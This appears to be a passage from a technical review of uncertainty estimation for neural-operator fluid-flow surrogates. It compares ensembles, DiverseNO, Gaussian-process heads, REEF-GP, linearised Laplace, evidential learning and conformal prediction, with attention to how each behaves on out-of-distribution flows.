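A constant k gives the heat equation. Setting k = uᵐ gives the porous medium equation, whose solution has a front that sharpens as m rises. In the Stefan problem, k is 1 where u exceeds a threshold u* and 0 elsewhere, which produces a moving jump. The networks received the parameter (k, m or u*) as input and predicted the solution. Mouli and colleagues tested each problem at three distances from the training range. For the heat equation, they trained on k from 1 to 5 and tested on 5–6, 6–7 and 7–8. They also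 tested advection, in which a jump moves at constant speed, and two-dimensional Darcy flow with a uniform permeability.

The table gives n-MeRCI at the largest shift, averaged over repeated runs except for Darcy flow. A value of 0 means that the estimated uncertainty is proportional to the error at every point. The last column shows DiverseNO, which Mouli and colleagues developed as a substitute for the ensemble that needs less computation.

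| Problem | Training range → test range | Laplace | Learned variance | Dropout | Ensemble | DiverseNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | k: 1–5 → 7–8 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Porous medium | m: 2–3 → 5–6 | 0.69 | 1.52 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Stefan | u*: 0.60–0.65 → 0.50–0.55 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Advection | speed: 1–2 → 3–3.5 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
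| Darcy | k: 3–4 → 5–6 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The ensemble is far ahead on the heat equation, but its lead shrinks on the problems with jumps, and on advection the learned variance does slightly better. By the formula printed in Mouli et al., a constant error bar scores about 0.36 on Gaussian errors, so the ensemble's error bars, which score 0.37 and 0.42, may give little information about where the errors are.

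On the Stefan problem, the Laplace method gave an accurate solution with reasonable error bars inside the training range, but outside it the predicted solution contained a large false oscillation. At the smallest shift, the Laplace uncertainty was concentrated near x = 0.4, where the prediction was accurate, and missed a false dip near x = 0.9. The oscillation appeared in a different place for each random seed. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks would therefore disagree wherever one of them oscillates, whereas samples drawn around a single network tend to repeat its oscillation.

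The heat and Darcy results are probably easier to achieve than they look. With a sine wave as the initial condition, the heat equation has the exact solution e^(−kt) sin x, so changing k changes only the height of the wave. If every member gets the shape right and the height wrong, both the error and the spread are proportional to |sin x|, and ranking points by spread also ranks them nearly perfectly by error, however large the error is. The same argument applies to Darcy flow with uniform permeability, whose solution is w(x)/k, where w does not depend on k. At a higher Reynolds number, the errors come mainly from vortices in the wrong places, and the spread and error need not have the same shape. None of the problems tested has a Reynolds number. The porous medium equation, with its sharpening front, is perhaps the closest to a flow at high Reynolds number, and there the ensemble scored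 0.20 and 0.22 on the two shifts towards larger m.

Even where the ensemble ranked the errors well, its calibration worsened. On the heat equation, the gap between stated and actual coverage grew from 0.13 inside the training range to 0.37 at the largest shift, compared with 0.49 for Laplace. Part of this gap follows from the good ranking. If the error is the same multiple of s at every point, the intervals contain none of the true values up to some confidence level and all of them above it. The plotted solutions stayed within three standard deviations of the ensemble mean.

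### Where the members differ

To explain the result, Mouli and colleagues compared the ten networks layer by layer. The weights of the Fourier layers differed widely. For example, one network used mainly the long waves in most of its channels, while another used all the available waves in all of them. The networks' internal features also differed, from the lifting layer to the second-to-last layer. The last layer removed these differences for inputs from the training range, so the ten outputs were nearly identical, but for unfamiliar inputs the differences remained in the outputs.

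Only differences in final outputs are strong evidence of useful diversity in an ensemble. Reordering a network's channels changes its weight maps and internal features but not its output, so two networks can look very different inside and compute the same function. Grogan and colleagues make a similar distinction between diversity of weights and diversity of functions. They warn that random starting weights and shuffled data do not always produce diverse functions, and cite a simple example by Gal in which an ensemble's members all converge to the same function. One remedy is an anchored ensemble, in which a penalty ties each member to its own random draw of weights from the prior, so that members can stay different wherever the data do not constrain them.

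### Less computation: DiverseNO and partial ensembles

An ensemble of K members needs K training runs, and K predictions for each case. Winovich and colleagues judge this generally impractical for real-time use without a lot of computing power. In Platenburg and colleagues' tests on cylinder wakes, the surrogates ran 3 to 16 times faster than the solver. A ten-member ensemble of the fastest surrogate would therefore be only 1.6 times faster than the solver, and one of the slowest would take about three times as long as the solver.

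DiverseNO keeps one network and gives it ten output layers, called heads. All the earlier layers are common to the ten. On their own the heads would end up nearly alike, so the loss has an extra term that pushes their weights θₘ apart:

(1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ ‖ûₘ(aᵢ) − uᵢ‖² / ‖uᵢ‖² − 2λ/(M(M−1)) Σ_{m<k} ‖θₘ − θₖ‖²

Here N is the number of training pairs and M the number of heads. The first term makes every head fit the training data, and the second lowers the loss as the heads' weights move apart. If the last layer is linear, each head outputs θₘ · φ, where φ holds the features at a point. Two heads can both fit the training flows only if (θₘ − θₖ) · φ is close to zero for all the features that those flows produce. The second term therefore pushes the heads' weights to differ along combinations of features that the training flows do not produce. When a new flow produces such a combination, the heads'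 predictions differ.

The developer cannot choose λ by validation error alone, because that would always lead to λ = 0. Mouli and colleagues take the largest λ that keeps the validation error within 10% of the best value found, a tolerance they call arbitrary. With λ = 0, DiverseNO's uncertainty estimates were much worse than the ensemble's, and they improved steadily as λ rose. Pushing the heads' predictions apart instead of their weights worked less well and also requires inputs from outside the training range.

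On the porous medium equation at the medium shift, DiverseNO had a mean squared error 49% to 80% lower than an ensemble that used about the same amount of computation, and a similar n-MeRCI. That ensemble had to divide its computation among ten smaller networks. On the Stefan problem, however, the full ensemble had better log scores than DiverseNO, both inside the training range and at every shift. DiverseNO's heads share every earlier layer, which probably leaves more points where the stated uncertainty is far too small. If the Fourier layers are wrong at a new Reynolds number, all the heads receive the same wrong features, which limits DiverseNO's ability to detect the error.

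NVIDIA lists other ways to obtain members, in order of decreasing diversity.

| Variant | How the members arise | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Separate runs with different random starts | K training runs |
| Snapshot ensemble | One run whose learning rate repeatedly jumps up and decays, with the weights saved at the end of each cycle | About one run |
| Checkpoint ensemble | The weights from the last K epochs of an ordinary run | None in training |
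| Input ensemble | One network applied to coarsened and remeshed versions of the same shape | None in training |

All four kinds of ensemble need K predictions per case. In a snapshot ensemble, each jump in the learning rate moves the weights out of the region where they have settled. Without the jumps, it is a checkpoint ensemble. Members from nearby epochs are closely related, so their spread is narrower even though the model is no more accurate. An input ensemble measures how sensitive the prediction is to the mesh, and would provide little information about predictions at a new Reynolds number.

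Two networks may be enough if a later step sets the size of the error bars. *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) trains one FNO on the original solutions and another on perturbed copies, and uses the difference between their predictions at each point as a raw uncertainty. It then scales this difference by conformal calibration on held-out flows. The resulting bands were consistently narrower than those from dropout and the Laplace approximation for the same total amount of data. The raw difference depends on the size of the perturbation, so it isn't meaningful as an error bar before calibration.

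### Wrong together

The main objection to ensembles is that agreement does not imply accuracy. An identity makes this precise. For K members and the true value u,

(1/K) Σ (ûᵢ − u)² = (ū − u)² + (1/K) Σ (ûᵢ − ū)²

The left side is the members' average squared error. On the right, the first term is the squared error of the ensemble's own prediction, and the last term is the members' spread. The user can compute the spread, but it does not include the ensemble's error.

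How much the spread misses depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. If every member has errors of the same size and any two members' errors have correlation r, then

(typical error of the mean / typical spread)² = (r + (1 − r)/K) / (1 − r)

For ten members this gives:

| Correlation between members' errors | Error of the mean ÷ spread |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 |
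| 0.99 | 10 |

More members hardly help when r is high: at 0.9 the ratio is still 3.0 with a hundred.

The accuracy gained by averaging gives a rough estimate of r, because averaging removes only the errors that members do not share. In the heat-equation test at the largest shift, a single network had a mean squared error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the mean of ten networks had 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the networks' errors had been independent, averaging would have cut the mean squared error tenfold. The small gain corresponds to an r of about 0.9, which would make the errors about three times the spread. The estimate is crude because both mean squared errors vary considerably between seeds, but even in this test, where the ensemble looked best, most of the error seems to have been shared by all its members.

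A new Reynolds number can correlate the members' errors even more strongly. If the surrogate trains at a single Reynolds number without viscosity as an input, as Shi's did, the data tightly constrain how it damps long waves. All the members would apply that damping to a less viscous flow and make nearly the same large error, with almost no spread. The short waves constrain the weights much less, so the members could differ there. Their disagreement would start in waves that carry little energy and reach the large structures only as a rollout proceeds.

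Mouli and colleagues' networks received the changed parameter as an input and had learned a trend in it from a range of values, which each training run could extend differently. Surrogates trained at several Reynolds numbers, with viscosity as an input, can also differ in this way, so an ensemble of them should be more likely to detect an unfamiliar value.

Ensemble members also share errors that come from their architecture. All members of an FNO ensemble drop the Fourier modes above the same cutoff. If 10% of a new flow's squared amplitude lies in waves that no member can reproduce, every member has a relative L2 error of at least 32% (√0.1), and the ensemble spread does not include the error from those missing waves. Members with different cutoffs or architectures would share fewer errors, though they would still share the training data.

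Prakash and Klasky (2026), in *Structure-preserving variational neural fields*, accept that disagreement between ensemble members can correlate with error on unfamiliar inputs, but argue that a surrogate also needs an explicit measure of how far a new case is from the known ones. They prefer Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty depends on the similarity between inputs.

Distance from the training data can also be a poor guide to error. In one of the turbulence-closure tests by Grogan and colleagues, most methods' uncertainty grew with that distance, but the error did not. The 40-member ensemble's uncertainty followed the pattern of the errors better, although it was overconfident at the border of the training data. If the published spreads are again read as variances, the ensemble's errors were about 2.4 and 1.9 times its spread in the two tests, compared with 13 and 49 times for dropout.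 The ensemble also had the best log score in both tests.

### Tests on more realistic flows

Recent tests on engineering problems change the geometry rather than the Reynolds number alone. Tangsali and colleagues trained five networks on 3,252 cars with sloping rear ends (Fastbacks) and tested them on 100 Fastbacks, 100 Notchbacks and 100 Estatebacks. The air speed and density were the same throughout. Notchbacks have a separate boot and resemble the training cars. Estatebacks have an extended roof and a blunt rear, and their wakes differ more from those in the training data.

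| Test cars | Pressure error relative to Fastbacks | Pressure spread relative to Fastbacks | AUROC | 95% coverage, raw | 95% coverage, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastback | 1 | 1 | – | 68% | 95.4% |
| Notchback | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 66% | 94.7% |
| Estateback | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 67% | 94.7% |

The raw intervals were about three times too narrow even on familiar cars. Averaging the five networks reduced the relative pressure error on Fastbacks only from 0.231 to 0.208, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the members' errors. A standard deviation computed from five values is also noisy, which raises the z-RMS further.

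Multiplying the ensemble's intervals by a constant factor fitted on 100 other Fastbacks corrected them, and this correction carried over to the other two styles better than it did for dropout or the Gaussian process. The ensemble was also the best of the three at identifying Estatebacks. It barely distinguished Notchbacks from Fastbacks, but the error on Notchbacks was only 4% higher.

The growth ratio for Estatebacks was still 0.82, because the pressure error rose by 35% and the pressure spread by 11%. Coverage probably held up because it averages over four predicted quantities, and the errors in the other three, the components of wall friction, rose much less. If a step in Reynolds number raised the error twentyfold, as in Shi's tests, the spread would have to grow far more than it did for these cars. Tangsali and colleagues did not include the ensemble in their extrapolation test on airfoils.

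*Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026) tested a turbulence closure on a flow geometry withheld from training. The closure uses a Bayesian network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Results from different random seeds varied more on the withheld flow, which is the effect an ensemble relies on. The Bayesian model's uncertainty also rose, mostly where the flow differed most from the training flows, but it was too small to account for the error and ranked the errors much less well than on familiar flows.

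Ensemble spread can appear to track error only because one member is undertrained. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026), which studies surrogates that predict the stability of the plasma edge in fusion machines, corrects an earlier report of a 0.69 rank correlation between ensemble spread and error. One member had not finished training when the ensemble was scored. With all the members trained, the correlation on in-distribution cases was about zero. The errors on those cases were nearly uniform, so there was little for any signal to rank. The spread is now used only to flag out-of-distribution cases.

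One undertrained ensemble member can create a correlation between spread and error. If K − 1 members agree on the correct value and one is off by δ, the error of the mean is |δ|/K and the spread is |δ|/√K. Both are proportional to |δ| at every point, so the spread ranks the errors perfectly even though it reflects only one bad network. Comparing the members' validation errors before computing the spread would reveal the problem.

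## Can a surrogate measure how far an input lies from its training data?

The simplest confidence signal is a range check, which warns the user when a new case's Reynolds number falls outside the range in the training data. The check takes almost no computation and would have flagged every one of Shi's test flows at Re 10,000. More elaborate methods measure how far a new case lies from the training data, usually with a Gaussian process, and convert that distance into an error bar.

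### What a range check misses

A range check doesn't show how large the error is. At unseen viscosities, PDE-JEPA's error barely changed on one set of flows and rose eightfold on another, and the check would flag both in the same way. It also accepts any value between the lowest and highest in the training data. A surrogate trained only at Re 40 and Re 4,000 passes the check at Re 400, although it has no training data near that value.

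The flow often depends on more than one parameter. Della Pia, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Autoencoders versus Numerical Analysis–Informed Manifold Learning for Navier–Stokes Flows*, study a rotating cylinder, where the flow changes type along several curves in the plane of Reynolds number and rotation rate. A case can lie within the training range of each parameter and still be separated from all the training data by one of these curves. Checking each range separately becomes less reliable as parameters are added. If the training cases fill a disc in the plane of two rescaled parameters, they cover 79% of the square that these checks accept. With ten parameters, the corresponding ball covers 0.25% of the box.

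Sometimes the user has no number to check, because a surrogate such as Shi's takes only vorticity frames as input. Geometry has no natural range either, but a distance between shapes can take its place. Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and Bostanabad (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning*, treat each shape as a cloud of points and compute the maximum mean discrepancy,

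MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

where x and x′ run over the points of one shape, y and y′ over those of the other, and k is a function that is 1 for coinciding points and falls to 0 as they move apart. Two identical clouds have a distance of zero.

All these checks look only at the input. NVIDIA points out that they miss failures that arise in the later layers of the network.

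### How a Gaussian process turns distance into variance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(z, z′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, and a common choice is

k(z, z′) = σ_f² exp( −(z − z′)² / (2ℓ²) )

where σ_f is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which values stay related. Given training inputs Z with known values v, the prediction at a new input z* has mean and variance

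mean = m(z*) + k(z*, Z) [K + λ²I]⁻¹ (v − m(Z))

variance = k(z*, z*) − k(z*, Z) [K + λ²I]⁻¹ k(Z, z*)

Here m is the prior mean, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and λ² is the noise variance. The subtracted term is the amount by which the data reduce the variance. Far from every training input, k(z*, Z) is close to zero, so the variance approaches its prior value and the mean approaches m.

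Suppose a Gaussian process predicts a drag coefficient from z = log₁₀ Re, with noise-free training cases at Re 1,000, 3,160 and 10,000. The prior standard deviation is 10% and the length scale is half a decade of Re.

| Re | Decades to the nearest training case | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,780 | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 17,800 | 0.25 | 3.7% |
| 31,600 | 0.5 | 7.2% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 9.9% |
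| 1,000,000 | 2 | 10.0% |

The uncertainty is larger at a Reynolds number of 17,800 than at 1,780, although both are a quarter of a decade from a training case, because only 1,780 has training data on both sides. Beyond 100,000 the uncertainty hardly changes, so it can't be used to tell a tenfold extrapolation from a hundredfold one.

The known values v affect the variance only through the fitted σ_f and ℓ, and the variance is sensitive to both. Setting the length scale ℓ to one decade lowers the standard deviation at Re 100,000 from 9.9% to 5.7%. If all the training cases have the same Reynolds number, the data contain no information about the length scale in Re, and the error bar at a new Reynolds number reflects only the developer's assumption.

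Prakash and Klasky apply such a kernel to the parameters of a flow, with a separate length scale for each, so it is sensitive to unusual combinations of parameters even when each value is within its training range. Their surrogate compresses the flow to a few numbers, and the Gaussian process variance determines how widely these vary. They tested it on a step profile moving at constant speed in one dimension. The training grid had 125 combinations of speed (0.8 to 1.2), height and starting position, and the test speeds ran from 0.4 to 1.6. Slightly outside the grid, the band of two standard deviations contained the true solution. Far outside, the prediction was badly wrong, but the band widened and still contained the true solution over most of the domain.

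Prakash and Klasky avoid computing the matrix inverse at every training step by training a small network to approximate the variance formula, using parameter values sampled within the convex hull of the parameters. If that is the hull of the training cases, the formula no longer guarantees that the uncertainty widens outside it, because the small network is extrapolating there too.

### Gaussian processes on a neural operator's features

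A neural operator's input is a whole function, which has no obvious length scale. A kernel can instead compare the network's internal features, since the last layers already represent each point of the flow as a list of numbers. But the kernel matrix K becomes very large. A set of 500 cars with 3,500 surface points each gives 1.75 million training points, so K would have about three trillion entries.

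NVIDIA's variational head replaces the operator's final layer with a Gaussian process that summarises the data by M inducing points, learned reference locations in feature space. It also learns a covariance S for the values at those locations. With K now the M × M kernel matrix, the epistemic variance is

k(z, z) − k(z, Z) K⁻¹ (K − S) K⁻¹ k(Z, z)

In the reference recipe, one network compresses 384 features to 16, and each output quantity has 1,024 inducing points. A second network predicts a noise variance at each point. One pass returns the predicted field, the epistemic variance and the total variance.

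The head is the hardest of NVIDIA's methods to train. Inducing points that start at random locations lie far from the real features, so the developer has to start them at features from actual flows. Training can also improve the likelihood by inflating the variance instead of correcting the mean, so the recipe adds a squared-error loss on the mean.

A related head predicts a single number per case, such as drag, from a pooled summary of the features. It learns the variance of the drag directly, which avoids the problem of correlated errors in a surface integral, but it doesn't show where the predicted field is uncertain.

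NVIDIA demonstrates the field head on the DrivAerStar cars by training on Fastbacks only and mapping the epistemic standard deviation of surface pressure on all three body styles. On the Notchback, the standard deviation stayed close to its level on Fastbacks. On the Estateback, it was highest over the extended roof and tailgate. This matches the order of the errors in the ensemble tests by Tangsali and colleagues, where pressure error rose far more on Estatebacks than on Notchbacks. The demonstration includes no errors, coverage or growth ratio for the head itself, so it is evidence that the variance responds to an unfamiliar shape, but not that it rises by the right amount.

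### Fitting the residuals of a frozen operator

REEF-GP, the method of Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues, leaves the trained operator unchanged and models its error:

1. Run the frozen operator on the training cases and compute the residual, the solver's value minus the prediction, at each point.
2. Collect the operator's features at that point from three layers: the first, the last, and the middle layer least similar to either. A small network compresses them to 64 numbers.
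3. Fit a zero-mean Gaussian process to the residuals. Its kernel is the product of one kernel for position, one for the compressed features and, where the problem has an input function, one for that. A further network predicts the noise variance.
4. For a new case, condition five copies of the Gaussian process on different random sets of 5,000 training points. Average their inverse variances, and add the predicted residual to the operator's output.

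Because the kernel is a product, a point that is far away in any one factor counts as unrelated to the training data.

The tests covered five benchmarks with varying geometry, each with 400 or 500 training cases. All the methods used Transolver. The table gives the NLPD (lower is better). The Laplace column uses LUNO, the linearisation method discussed below.

| Benchmark | Error of the plain operator | REEF-GP | Ensemble of 5 | Dropout | Laplace |
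|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress in an elastic solid | 1.68% | 2.83 | 2.45 | 19.87 | 2.80 |
| Transonic airfoil | 1.24% | −3.51 | −3.46 | −3.38 | −3.07 |
| Pipe | 0.52% | −4.73 | −6.32 | −5.58 | −4.63 |
| ShapeNet cars | 8.62% | 2.84 | 4.16 | 17.21 | 33.55 |
| Ahmed body (a simplified car) | 6.62% | 4.21 | 4.20 | 15.10 | 16.95 |

REEF-GP matched or beat the ensemble on three of the five, and adding it to a trained operator took about a tenth of the extra training time that the ensemble needed. The ensemble's mean prediction was more accurate on all five. The airfoil flows obey the Euler equations, which have no viscosity and therefore no Reynolds number. The Reynolds number varies in the Ahmed data, but the test cases come from the same range as the training cases.

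REEF-GP did worse than dropout on the pipe flows. Its NLPD of −4.73 and CRPS of 0.00082 almost exactly match the −4.74 and 0.00082 that a constant standard deviation of 0.0035 would give if the errors were much smaller than that. The probable cause is the method's minimum noise variance of 0.001, which keeps the error bars wide even where the operator is very accurate.

Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues also sorted the test shapes into quarters by their MMD distance from the training shapes. On the ShapeNet cars, REEF-GP's error rose from 6.5% in the nearest quarter to 10.7% in the farthest, and its NLPD rose from 2.29 to 3.42. If the error bars had grown in proportion to the error, the NLPD would have risen by only about ln(10.7/6.5) = 0.5, assuming pressures of similar size in each quarter. It rose by 1.1, so the error bars grew too little. The ensemble's error bars were further from keeping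 pace, since its NLPD rose by 1.7 when the expected rise was also 0.5. The Laplace NLPD rose from 20 to 47. On the pipes, REEF-GP's NLPD barely changed between quarters, but error bars that are far too wide would also produce a stable NLPD.

Another test reduced the number of training airfoils from 750 to 50. The error rose from 1.0% to 9.7%, and the error bars widened, but the NLPD rose by 3.9, compared with the 2.2 expected if the error bars had widened in proportion to the error. One reason may be that REEF-GP learns from residuals on the cases used to train the operator, and an overfitted operator has smaller residuals on those cases than on new shapes.

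The method needs features attached to points in space, which Transolver has. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues leave Fourier neural operators, time-dependent flows and vector-valued outputs to future work.

### Linearised operators as Gaussian processes

*Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* reaches a Gaussian process from the opposite direction, starting with uncertain weights. The method, LUNO, treats the operator as an ordinary function f(a, x) of the input a and the position x together. Programmers call the conversion between this form and one that returns a whole function "currying". The covariance J Σ Jᵀ, which links the points of one predicted field, then also links different inputs:

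Cov[ f(a, x), f(a′, x′) ] = J(a, x) Σ J(a′, x′)ᵀ

where J holds the derivatives with respect to the weights. This gives the uncertainty of the difference in drag between two wings, which may be much smaller than the uncertainty of either drag if their errors rise and fall together.

With a Laplace approximation, this variance equals the Gaussian process posterior variance above for the kernel J Jᵀ/κ, where κ is the strength of the prior on the weights. Unlike a distance-based kernel, this one has a prior variance proportional to the squared size of J, so the variance has no fixed level to return to away from the training data. A new flow gets a wider error bar if it produces larger derivatives and a narrow one if its derivatives are small or similar to those on the training data, however far it lies from that data.

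### Evidential learning

Evidential learning also produces an error bar in one pass, but without a kernel. The network outputs four numbers at each point: a mean γ and three positive numbers n, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and noise variances. From these,

noise variance = β / (α − 1), epistemic variance = β / (n(α − 1))

The number n acts like a count of observations supporting the mean, so a large n gives a small epistemic variance. Training fits the four outputs to the data and adds a penalty when the evidence is high and the error is large.

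This construction does not refer to the training inputs, so outside the training range n is whatever the network extrapolates, like the error bar of a network that predicts its own variance. A penalty on errors can teach the network to lower n only on the flows it trains on.

### A test on progressively stranger flows

*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on a surrogate for molecular simulation. In the original set-up, a conventional solver handles a large flow and a molecular solver computes a small box inside it. The surrogate replaces the molecular solver with an autoencoder that compresses the velocity field in the box and a recurrent network that advances the compressed state in time.

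The training boxes lay where vortices form behind a cylinder. The test sets were boxes from regions farther away, where the vortices decay; Couette flow, the steady linear profile between a moving plate and a fixed one; and random numbers of similar size. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last three rows are for the full surrogate, which Ebert and colleagues tested with only three methods.

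| Method | Decaying vortices | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder: ensemble of 6 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder: Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autoencoder: evidential | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Autoencoder: dropout | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder: Laplace | 0.49 | below 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Full surrogate: ensemble | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Full surrogate: Gaussian process | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
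| Full surrogate: evidential | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On Couette flow, the Laplace method gave almost every unfamiliar case a lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. This may be partly because the method used at most 30 weights and a diagonal covariance.

The Gaussian process's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Ebert and colleagues chose its kernel settings by a grid search for the best separation between familiar and unfamiliar data. The method was therefore tuned on the kind of shift on which it was scored. The ensemble's drop in performance in the full surrogate is also partly an artefact. All its recurrent networks were trained on the output of one autoencoder, but the test paired them with other autoencoders, whose compressed states were not in their training data.

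The Gaussian process also gave Couette flow a higher uncertainty than it gave random numbers. Couette flow is simple and might be easy to predict, but its compressed states form a tight cluster far from the training data. Ebert and colleagues caution that the method can flag flows on which the surrogate works well. Their comparison reports prediction errors only on the familiar flows, so it does not show how often that happened. None of the three shifts was a change of Reynolds number alone.

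### How the distance disappears

A kernel on learned features detects an unfamiliar flow only if that flow's features differ from those of the training flows. Training at a single Reynolds number does not teach a network to keep flows at other Reynolds numbers distinct, which also weakens last-layer Laplace. Researchers call the loss of these differences feature collapse.

Compressing the 384 features to the 16 numbers that reach NVIDIA's kernel adds to the risk, because it may remove the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases. NVIDIA advises measuring how well the two separate both before and after compression. Long length scales can also hide the difference. If a kernel has one length scale per feature, a feature with a very long length scale has almost no effect, and if all the length scales grow, every flow looks equally familiar. The recipe therefore caps them at 2.0.

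REEF-GP relies on spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor. This stops the compression from mapping nearby inputs far apart, but distant inputs can still end up close together. Even a network that maps every input to the same point satisfies the limit, so the method still depends on which differences between inputs are preserved when the network is fitted to the training residuals.

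Normalising the features can hide how far an input lies from the training data. A common method divides each feature vector by its length, which maps (1, 2) and (10, 20) to the same point. Unfamiliar inputs often produce feature vectors of unusual length, so the discarded length may be the best way to detect them. NVIDIA's remedy keeps the direction and gives the kernel the length as an extra input.

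The epistemic term can also be wrongly credited with detecting unfamiliar flows when the noise term is responsible. Suppose that the epistemic standard deviation is 0.5% and the noise 2% on familiar flows, and that they are 0.6% and 6% on a new flow. The total rises from 2.1% to 6.0% and clearly flags the new flow, though the distance-based epistemic term has hardly changed. The rise comes from the noise network, an ordinary network that is extrapolating and might predict less noise on another new flow. NVIDIA recommends scoring the two terms separately. When Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues replaced the noise network with a constant on the airfoils, the NLPD changed only from −3.51 to −3.41, within the variation between seeds, but they did not score the Gaussian process term alone.

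### Distance-aware does not mean calibrated

Even when the features change, the variance measures distance in units set by the developer or the fit. NVIDIA therefore advises checking the variance's scale on held-out cases before using it as an error bar. It expects the correction to be modest because the head is trained on real residuals, but a correction fitted on familiar flows doesn't change the growth ratio.

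The prior also limits how large the standard deviation can get, and the limit depends on what the Gaussian process models. A process that predicts the flow field itself needs a prior wide enough to cover the field's variation. On a flow far from the training data, its mean reverts to an average value and its standard deviation to roughly the size of that variation, so the prediction is poor but the error bar is fairly realistic. A process fitted to residuals, as in REEF-GP, has a prior sized to explain the operator's errors on the training flows. If those errors are about 2%, the distance-based standard deviation levels off near 2% at any Reynolds number. An actual error of 40% would then make the interval 20 times too narrow. Only the noise network could widen it further, and that network does not measure how far an input lies from the training data.

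## What does conformal prediction guarantee for a predicted flow field?

Error bars from dropout, an ensemble or a Gaussian process depend on choices such as the dropout rate or the prior, and they are often several times too small. Conformal prediction sets the size of its error bars from the surrogate's errors on solved flows that were not in its training data. The resulting bands provably contain the solution in a stated share of new cases, however inaccurate the surrogate is. This share is an average over a population of flows, so the guarantee does not apply to each flow separately. It also does not cover flows from outside that population, such as those at an unseen Reynolds number.

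### One interval from 99 solved cases

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained surrogate:

1. Hold out n solved cases from training. They form the calibration set.
2. Run the frozen surrogate on each case and compute a nonconformity score, a single number that grows as the prediction gets worse.
3. Choose α, the share of new cases in which the band may miss the solution.
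4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. For a new case, report every value whose score would be at most q. If the score is the absolute error, this is the prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose a surrogate predicts the drag coefficients of cars, with n = 99 calibration cars and α = 0.1, so k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest calibration error is 0.012 and the surrogate predicts 0.300 for a new car, the interval runs from 0.288 to 0.312.

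If k is larger than n, no calibration score is large enough, and the interval is infinite. A 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% interval 19 and a 98% interval 49. Each case is a solver run that the developer cannot use for training.

### Why the guarantee holds on average

The new car's unknown score and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. If the 100 cars are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the scores are ranked from smallest to largest (ignoring ties). It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, which happens with probability 90/100.

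In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The added 1 in the formula for k accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration cars, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule uses the 91st. The argument does not depend on the surrogate, the equations or the distribution of the errors, but the developer must fix the surrogate and the score before looking at the calibration cases.

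The 90% is partly an average over calibration sets, because q depends on which cases are drawn. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) shows that if the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For n = 99, the mean coverage is 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. For n = 999, the standard deviation falls to 1 point.

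The guarantee is also an average over flows. Suppose the air stays attached to the rear window on nine out of ten cars and separates on the tenth. Intervals that contain the true drag of every car with attached flow and of none with separated flow have 90% coverage, but they are useless to an engineer whose car has separated flow. *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* notes that exact coverage for every individual input is generally impossible without assumptions about the data. A developer can obtain the guarantee for known groups, such as ranges of Reynolds number, by calibrating separately on solved cases from each group.

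### Scaled scores

A constant half-width suits a drag coefficient better than a flow field, where errors differ greatly from place to place. The usual remedy is to divide the error by some prior estimate of uncertainty σ:

score = |u − û| / σ

band = û ± qσ

The estimate σ can come from dropout, an ensemble, a Gaussian process or a second network. Some researchers build the score from the residual of the governing equations instead. Doubling σ everywhere halves q and leaves the band unchanged, so σ determines only the band's shape, while calibration determines its size.

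In an invented example, a surrogate has errors of up to 10% in the wake, which fills a tenth of the domain, and up to 1% elsewhere. The band must contain the error everywhere.

| Estimate σ | q | Half-width in the wake | Half-width elsewhere | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Proportional to the error (10 in the wake, 1 elsewhere) | 1 | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
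| The wrong way round (1 in the wake, 10 elsewhere) | 10 | 10% | 100% | 91% |

All three bands contain the solution equally often, because the proof does not depend on the quality of σ. If σ is poor, it may be small where the errors are large. Calibration then has to raise q until the band covers those errors, which also widens the band everywhere else.

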